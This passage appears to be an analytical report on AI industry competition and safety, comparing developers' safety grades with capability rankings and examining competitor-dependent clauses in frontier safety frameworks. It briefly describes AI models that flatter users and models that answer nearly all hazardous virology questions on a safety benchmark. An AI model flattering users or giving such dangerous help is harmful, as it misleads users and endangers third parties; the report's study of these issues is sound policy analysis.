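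By contrast, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found that web browser companies patched flaws faster when fewer companies controlled the market, although the benefit was smaller when one company was too dominant. Browsers are free to use and earn money from advertising. Many people also use AI chatbots for free, so browsers may be a closer comparison than software that customers buy.

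Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that companies patched severe flaws sooner than mild ones. Companies were also slower to patch flaws that had not appeared in public warnings from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of security problems. They thus seem to respond both to how much harm a flaw could do and to how many people know about it.

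### Who suffers from the defect

Competition rewards companies for giving customers what they want, so its effect on a defect depends largely on whether customers want that defect fixed. Some defects are *borne by customers*, meaning the people who chose the product suffer most of the harm. A security flaw is mostly of this kind, because it exposes the user's own files and passwords, even if attackers can also use the computer to attack someone else. A company that leaves such a flaw unpatched gives its users a reason to switch.

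Other defects are *borne by others*. When an inspector passes a car that pollutes too much, the driver saves the cost of a repair and everybody nearby breathes the exhaust. The driver doesn't want this defect repaired, and a second station nearby makes it easier to find an inspector who will overlook it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports a similar pattern among carmakers. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car behaved. In models built on actual emissions data, fiercer competition, measured partly by how many similar cars a buyer could choose from, was associated with more cheating.

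Competition can also lower quality when users would prefer better work. Protein structures are an example. Drug designers need accurate ones, and anyone can look up the structures' quality scores, but scientists earn much of their reward by being first. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that teams who lose a race receive 21 percent fewer citations. A few months' delay can therefore hurt a scientist more than a visible loss of quality.

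The distinction between customers and others does not explain everything. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), companies in more competitive markets tended to commit less misconduct, spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Many of the people they protected were probably workers, not customers. Companies that misbehaved later lost ground in their markets, but the loss was significant only where competition was strong. Customers, or the rivals competing for them, can evidently punish harm to other people once it becomes known. This is much less likely in vehicle inspection, where the customer benefits from the misconduct and so has good reason to keep quiet.

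### Defects in AI models

This reasoning gives different predictions for different AI defects. The table extrapolates from the other industries and assumes that users can switch easily between developers.

| Defect in an AI model | Who suffers most | What users tend to want | Likely effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that does not run | The user | A repair | Faster repair |
| States falsehoods convincingly | The user, often without noticing | A repair, if they notice | Little effect |
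| Flatters the user | The user | Often more of the same | Slower repair |
| Helps with break-ins or fraud | Other people | Fewer refusals | Weaker safeguards |
| Has a dangerous ability that nobody tested | Other people | An earlier release | Less testing |

Flattery is a difficult case because users may enjoy a defect that harms them. Safeguards against crime raise a different problem. Few users want help with a break-in, but a model that refuses criminals will also refuse some honest security engineers, who may then move to a more permissive rival. A developer that weakens the safeguard to keep these engineers could also help criminals.

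Even for defects that users notice, competition may make developers more tolerant before release and less tolerant afterward. If the first company to release a new ability gets most of the attention, developers, like the protein scientists, have reason to release before the work is finished. Once the model is on sale, complaints and cancelled subscriptions give them a reason to repair what users dislike. They face no similar pressure over a dangerous ability that nobody has tested, at least until someone uses it to cause harm that people can trace to the model.

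This helps separate competitive pressure from concern about hazard more sharply. Many of the most dangerous defects, such as help with cyberattacks, harm people who never chose the product, whereas a developer guided by competition would first fix whatever drives its users away. If a company quickly repairs harmless faults that annoy its users but releases models without testing for dangerous abilities, concern about hazard explains its choices poorly. But this pattern would not prove that competition caused them, since a monopolist also has little commercial reason to protect people who aren't its customers. For competition to be the cause, the neglect would have to grow as rivals multiplied or drew closer. The effect would probably also have to be large for anyone to detect it, because Bennett and colleagues found an effect of 0.089 percentage points in 28 million tests, and one that small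 would be invisible among ten AI developers.

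## Safety grades and race position of nine AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of how AI developers handle safety. The July 2026 edition from the Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. The companies nearest the front of the race have the best grades. This pattern is weaker in test results that depend less on what companies publish, and it was weaker half a year earlier.

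### How the panel grades companies

The Institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its safeguards. They use system cards, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. The July edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six domains, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator in a domain, and not every expert grades every domain. A company's score is the average of its six domain scores, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

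The table averages the letter grades of the three highest-scoring companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and of the other six.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Top three | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | 2.23 | 0.80 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger safeguards | 2.33 | 0.68 |
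| Existential Safety | 4 | Research on controlling advanced AI | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | 2.23 | 0.33 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing rules for model behaviour | 2.90 | 0.95 |

The top three companies lead by about two points in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing, where companies earn credit mostly for what they document. They lead by 1.4 points in Current Harms, where outside tests count for more.

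### Measuring race position

Testing whether race position matters requires a measure of it that does not include safety. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. One benchmark would not be enough, because strong models soon score close to 100 percent on it and developers often report results on different benchmarks.

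Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, both on the same scale, and the model's expected result is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *α* is how steeply results on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *α* is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88 percent and a model one unit below scores 12 percent. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test then still get comparable numbers, provided that other models took both tests. Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has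 150.

A single number hides differences in which tasks each company's models do well. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models did the reverse. But the choice of index may not matter much for broad comparisons. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, retested two of its hypotheses with a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis and got results in the same direction.

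The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so seven points equal roughly six months of progress. DeepSeek's best model in April 2026 scored almost the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

### The rank correlation

The table ranks each company by the best model it had released by 3 June 2026, when the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

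| Company | Best model | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 1 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 2 | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 4 | 1.32 | 4 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 5 | 0.87 | 6 | 1 |
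| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | 6 | 0.88 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 149.7 | 7 | 0.47 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 148.9 | 8 | 0.65 | 7 | 1 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 135.3 | 9 | 0.33 | 9 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

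where *n* is the number of companies. Six companies differ by one place and three by none, so the squared differences add up to 6. With nine companies, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 9 × 80 = 720, and *ρ* is 1 − 36/720 = 0.95. Of the 362,880 possible ways to order nine companies, only 64 agree this closely with a given ranking, so chance is a poor explanation.

The exact order in the table is uncertain. Epoch AI's margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba could trade places. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 six days after the cut-off. ProPakistani reported that it scored one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, but another version of Epoch AI's table puts it 0.3 points below. Mistral is ranked by a model from May 2025 because Epoch AI has no score for the newer model that the Institute assessed. The correlation changes little when the ranking is varied. It is 0.97 if Anthropic and OpenAI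 swap places, 0.93 without Mistral, and 0.93 with an earlier set of Epoch AI scores that puts Google ahead of Anthropic.

### Benchmarks that depend less on disclosure

A company can raise its grade by publishing more, even if its models stay the same. The Current Harms domain includes four sets of benchmark results that are harder to raise this way. HELM Safety combines five tests, which cover topics such as discrimination and help with violence. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses 5,694 requests that regulations or company policies forbid. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy and four other qualities, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) combines six tests, including one of whether a model lies under pressure. None of the four has results for Meta, so the ranks below run from 1 to 8. The combined rank orders the companies by their average rank on the four.

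| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) | Combined rank | Capability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | 6 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | 7 | 6 |
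| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | 5 | 7 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | 8 | 8 |

Capability has a correlation of 0.79 with the combined rank and 0.93 with the same eight companies' overall grades. Mistral, which is last on every measure, accounts for much of the first correlation. Without Mistral it falls to 0.68, below the roughly 0.79 needed for statistical significance with seven companies. With all eight companies, capability's correlation with the separate benchmarks ranges from 0.60 to 0.74. The leaders' models therefore probably behave somewhat better, but the grades exaggerate the difference.

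Google DeepMind is the main exception. It ranks third in capability and in overall grade, but its model did about as well on these tests as xAI's. One of the CAIS tests measures help with dangerous virology, which is among the most hazardous defects in the set. It asks expert questions about viruses that specialists judged too dangerous to answer, and the worst possible score is 100. Google's model scored 99.5, which seems to mean that it answered nearly all the questions. The models from four followers, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, did just as badly. OpenAI's model scored 84.0. The model from xAI, also a follower, scored 43.9, close to the 42.3 scored by Anthropic's, the strictest of the leaders' models.

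The benchmarks have faults. Google's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 must be a mistake, since its four category scores all lie between 0.81 and 0.85. Alibaba has no result for one of the six CAIS tests, and the other Chinese models did badly on that test. Correcting either fault would not change the combined order. A model can also do well on AIR-Bench by refusing too many requests. Z.ai's model scores highest on AIR-Bench but lowest on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness.

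### Changes since December 2025

In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where capabilities are public, a closer race makes every developer less safe. If that holds for these companies, their grades should fall when the gaps between them narrow. The table compares each company's grades from December 2025 and July 2026 with its distance from the leader at the start of December and on 3 June.

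| Company | Points behind, December 2025 | Points behind, June 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 0 | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 3.0 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 6.2 | C | C |
| Meta | 20.4 | 6.7 | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8.5 | 8.1 | D− | D− |
| Z.ai | 12.5 | 10.6 | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | 6.8 | 11.6 | D | F |
| xAI | 6.3 | 12.4 | D | F |

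Four grades fell and one rose over the six months. But the average distance from the leader only shrank from 7.7 points to 7.3, so this period is a poor test of the prediction. A longer comparison isn't possible because the grades don go back to the last long lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute published its first edition in November 2024, after that lead had ended. Epoch AI reports that no later lead has lasted much more than three months.

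DeepSeek and xAI fell five or six points further behind the leader and their safety grades dropped to an F, while Meta gained the most ground and was the only company whose grade improved. These cases fit the idea that companies skimp on safety when they fall behind, but Google and Z.ai do not. Google lost as much ground as DeepSeek and xAI and kept its C, and Z.ai gained a little ground and got a worse grade.

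Some of the grade changes may have little to do with the companies' conduct. The Institute added indicators for safety incidents and military work, and Robert Trager, an author of two of the race models discussed earlier, joined the panel. xAI had answered every previous survey but did not answer this one. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage of the Institute's report still lists its grade as a C+.

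The correlation between safety grade and race position among these eight companies was only 0.73 with the December data, partly because Meta was far behind in the race but had the same grade as xAI and DeepSeek. The June 2026 correlation of 0.95 may therefore overstate how closely safety practices usually follow race position.

### Safety frameworks and White House commitments

Two other scorecards cover some of the same companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It credits only what a company wrote in its framework, and gives less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm promises.

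The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic had 34 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The correlation between these five companies' scores and their capability ranks is only 0.10 with the ranks from December 2025, because Google had the most capable model of the five and Meta the least capable, but 0.80 with the ranks from June 2026. Five companies are far too few to conclude much from either figure, and the result depends heavily on the date. The Abu Dhabi company G42, which is in neither ranking, came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework.

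A company's safety framework is also a poor guide to how it behaves. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised to share its test results.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point whenever a company had published evidence, by the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI.

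As in the AI Safety Index, companies near the front score higher. But many of the others, such as Adobe and Palantir, are not mainly AI developers, and some of the commitments hardly apply to them. Wang and colleagues also counted a missing document as a failure, even though the companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments.

### Leaders, followers and the race models

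Safety grades correlate strongly with race position, with the leaders tending to have better grades, so these leaders probably did not get ahead by skimping on safety more than everyone else. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, skimping moves a team up the ranking, so if developers differed mainly in how much they skimped, the leaders would have the worst grades.

However, leaders are safer in the version of the model with private capabilities. With nine teams and the enmity of 0.4 used earlier, a team of capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.24 and a team of capability 0.5 chooses 0.12. The stronger team takes more precautions and is still ahead, so the model reproduces the pattern in the grades.

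In that version, though, the leader also skimps on safety. We can't tell from the grades whether the real leaders do, because nobody knows how Anthropic or OpenAI would behave without rivals. No company scored above C+, and the four highest scorers have all weakened earlier promises to pause development, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

Differences in how dangerous the companies' models are could produce the same pattern. The panel grades every company against the same standards, however capable its models are. A follower that doesn't test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon gets a low grade even if the model is too weak to be much help.

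Comparing companies with models of similar capability partly solves this problem. In December 2025 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 150.5 and 149.6, and both companies had a C+. In June 2026 Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI had models that scored between 148.9 and 150.7, but Z.ai had a D− and the other two had an F. Lower capability cannot explain why these three did worse. They could still argue that their releases added little risk, because by then several companies sold models at least as capable.

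Money explains some of the differences in grades, but not xAI's F. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. DeepSeek also got an F, but used about a fiftieth as much computation for its V4 Pro as xAI used for Grok 4. Meta and Alibaba also have the resources of very large companies, but got a D+ and a D−. A lack of resources is a more plausible explanation for the grades of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

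### Silence, judgement and Mistral's objection

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Each company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't, and the two groups averaged 1.83 and 0.58. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it lets a company describe practices it hasn't made public. A company that didn't answer may still have good safeguards, or it may have nothing to report. Survey participation doesn't fully explain why more capable companies tend to score higher, because the same tendency appears within each group, but groups of five and four provide only weak evidence.

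The same uncertainty affects the rest of the evidence. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice and must assume official reports are truthful. The gap between 0.93 for the overall grades and 0.79 for the benchmarks roughly indicates how much this uncertainty matters, although the grades also cover practices that no benchmark measures.

The reviewers' own views may matter too. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that several of them, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are well known for their worries about advanced AI. Lowering every grade equally would leave the ranking unchanged, but some indicators reward companies whose leaders speak openly about catastrophic risk. This helps Anthropic and hurts Mistral, whose leaders tend to play down that risk. The Institute keeps individual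 grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

Mistral objects that the Index penalises open-weight developers. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. It also said that the framework does not suit its approach, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The objection has some force, because one indicator covers whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of its models, and no company can reliably prevent this once the parameters are public. If Mistral expects its customers to add their own controls, its models' weak refusals are partly a design choice.

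Most of the indicators, however, apply equally to open-weight developers. Mistral could publish a whistleblower policy or let outsiders test its models before release. Stelling and colleagues list it among the companies that promised a safety framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published one. It still had none in June 2026. A developer can also release a model's parameters and still withhold other information. In its *Mistral Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM gave the company no credit for disclosing how it collects training data from the web. Z.ai, which also releases the parameters of its best model, refused 94 percent of the forbidden requests in AIR-Bench, compared with Mistral's 40 percent.

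## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have some kind of clause about competitors in their safety frameworks. Each developer explains in advance how its rivals could affect its precautions, so outsiders don't have to infer this from grades or benchmark results. Anthropic's rules are the most detailed, and they depend explicitly on whether the company is ahead.

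### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. Appendix A lists three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do. Two of them involve *highly capable* models, which Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic reaches that threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

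The *lead commitment* applies when Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control. The obligation ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

The *matching commitment* applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is close to having a highly capable model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do, and delay until it can.

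Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. This promise doesn't necessarily involve a delay.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead but no strong safety argument | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Rivals are close, all have strong safeguards, and Anthropic's are weaker | Yes, until it matches them |
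| Rivals are close, and one of them has weak safeguards | No |
| Rivals are close, and Anthropic can't tell how good their safeguards are | No |
| Anthropic is probably ahead but lacks clear evidence | No, unless the matching commitment applies |
| A rival has one better safeguard that is cheap to copy | No, but it must try to match it |
| The model is dangerous but not highly capable | No |

These are minimum obligations. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer, but it doesn't promise to pause.

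A single careless competitor near the threshold releases Anthropic from the matching commitment. Suppose each competitor near the threshold has an 80 percent chance, independent of the others, of having strong safeguards that Anthropic can verify. The commitment would then apply 64 percent of the time with two competitors and 41 percent of the time with four. Adding competitors therefore tends to weaken Anthropic's obligations, which is the direction most race models predict.

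### Comparison with the race models

The lead commitment works in the same direction as Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, where a leader with a larger margin takes more precautions. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, needs five more months to complete its safety argument, and considers any lead of more than two months significant. (The policy defines neither "significant" nor "soon".) If Anthropic stops and its rivals continue, after four months its lead is down to two months, and the commitment lapses with a month of safety work unfinished. With a lead of nine months, Anthropic could finish the work and still be four months ahead. The commitment can therefore force a delay only until Anthropic's lead is no longer significant.

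The policy differs from Armstrong's model when developers are level. Tied teams in that model take no precautions, but Anthropic must still match its competitors' precautions if all of them are careful. This requirement is closer to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as the other does. But those firms can always see each other's progress, while Anthropic would need strong evidence about safeguards that its competitors may keep private.

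Appendix A also gives a developer that is behind its competitors little reason to wait. If a careless rival reached the threshold before Anthropic did, neither the lead commitment nor the matching commitment would require Anthropic to delay.

The policy as a whole ties precautions to competitors most closely where the hazard is greatest. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry, whatever other companies do. For models that automate AI research, it makes no such prediction and explains that it can't guarantee safety on its own. In the regression described earlier, this would make *k* positive, meaning that race position matters more as hazard rises. The difficulty of meeting the standard could explain the difference as well as competition does. At the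 higher threshold, the standard includes preventing the best-equipped governments from stealing a model and even Anthropic's chief executive from misusing one, which a company without rivals might also struggle to do.

### From the 2023 pause commitment to version 3.4

Anthropic's original promise was simpler. In September 2023, version 1.0 of the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

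The promise survived three revisions, although Anthropic loosened some of the rules around it. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six and replaced predefined tests with a more general argument that a model was far enough from its thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level in advance. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of employees whose theft attempts its security had to withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which made that last change, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

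*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. So even under the versions before 2026, competitors could affect Anthropic's obligations, but only if Anthropic rewrote the policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up an unconditional safety promise because of what it expected competitors to do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates plans that the company expects to carry out regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged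 that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Later revisions were smaller. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that this was already true of version 3.0. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, more power over outside reviews. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

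The July revision, version 3.4, matters more for competition because it changed the threshold for calling a model highly capable. In February, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the best sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. This is a demanding standard. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement in a year.

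Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace was steady or slowing. It said it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Whatever the motive, the change narrows when the lead and matching commitments apply. Version 3.4 was still the current policy when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examined it on 12 November.

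### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's safeguard requirements are fixed by default, but the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets it relax them if another company develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

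The last condition is weak on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 20 percent, OpenAI could reduce its figure to 21 percent and still meet the condition by being more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

Google DeepMind tied its Frontier Safety Framework more closely to competitors' behaviour in the second version. In the first, from May 2024, it wrote that it would pause development or deployment, or add other protective measures, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready. In the second, from February 2025, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. Unlike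 OpenAI, it didn't list conditions that a competitor's behaviour would have to meet.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack in a way that it couldn't prevent, and promised to stop developing any such model. On a plain reading, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model already makes possible. The test is therefore more lenient for a follower than for a leader, since most of what a follower's models can do is already possible with other models. Meta limited that leniency by also promising not to release models in a lower risk category, which covers those that give attackers significant help.

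Anthropic also has rules about marginal risk. They govern how it makes and explains a decision, but don't limit how much risk it may add. If it judges that AI systems like its own impose high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.

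### How much risk one more developer adds

The marginal risk argument is easy to overstate when the danger grows with the number of users. In a hypothetical market, five developers each have 100 million users. Without safeguards, there is a 1 percent chance each year that at least one of a developer's users will carry out a catastrophic attack with the model's help. If four developers have no safeguards, the yearly risk is 3.9 percent. If the fifth drops its safeguards too, the risk rises to 4.9 percent.

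The fifth developer adds 0.96 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the full point it would have added if all its rivals had been careful. The rivals' carelessness makes the world more dangerous but barely reduces the harm from the fifth developer's own decision.

The added risk is smaller if blocked attackers switch to other developers. If everyone whom the fifth developer blocked used an unsafe rival instead, removing its safeguards would add no risk. If half of them switched, removing the safeguards would add about 0.5 points. A developer that invokes marginal risk therefore needs to show that unsafe alternatives exist and how readily attackers switch to them. Patient attackers with technical skills probably switch more often than people who act on impulse.

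Repeated use of the argument can also raise the baseline risk. Once one developer has dropped its safeguards, each later developer can point to the risk that already exists. In this example, five decisions that each add about one percentage point take the yearly risk from zero to 4.9 percent.

Anthropic's main justification for version 3.0 is instead that a careful developer that stops will lose its influence over everyone else. In the example, suppose the fifth developer can stay in business only by releasing its model without safeguards. To offset the risk it adds, its influence would have to reduce the risk from each of the other four by a quarter. That could happen if it produced useful safety research and its rivals adopted it, but that is a lot to expect from one company.

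*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way such influence works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits choose the company for a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes it works best for a leading company, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even Anthropic's own practices are inadequate.

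No developer appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses to justify weaker safeguards for a particular model. OpenAI would have to announce it if it did. On automated research, Anthropic had little need to argue in its August 2026 Risk Report that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because it judged the catastrophic risk from its own models to be low in absolute terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with that judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

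### The November 2026 threshold statement

Anthropic's commitments came closer to applying in November 2026, shortly before the company's initial public offering. According to Zinner, Anthropic had warned in its draft prospectus that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

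The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. It wrote there that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling of progress that it expects but has not yet observed.

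Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier. In its August report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not.

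Some consequences of meeting the threshold don't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, to run ambitious security research, and to test its models systematically for dangerous goals. It must also obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the report's conclusions.

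The lead commitment requires Anthropic to delay only if it has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model. Anthropic doesn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to be one. A future model may be, but Zinner notes that the company hasn't specified which models it has in mind or when it expects them. The condition could therefore be met soon, if it hasn't been already.

The lead commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, and Amodei's description of the race makes such evidence unlikely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei also mentions giving up parts of Anthropic's "commercial lead", but having more customers doesn't show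 that competitors are far from automating their research.

The lead commitment therefore probably doesn't apply. This is uncertain mainly because a competitor a few months behind in released models could be further behind, or ahead, in automating research. Anthropic doesn't seem to have taken a public position on whether the commitment applies. In the November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

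The matching commitment probably doesn't apply either, because it requires Anthropic to have strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold has its risks under control. No company scored above a C+ in the July *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic thus seems to have met the highest threshold in its policy while in a close race with competitors whose safety is uncertain, and Appendix A doesn't require a delay in that situation.

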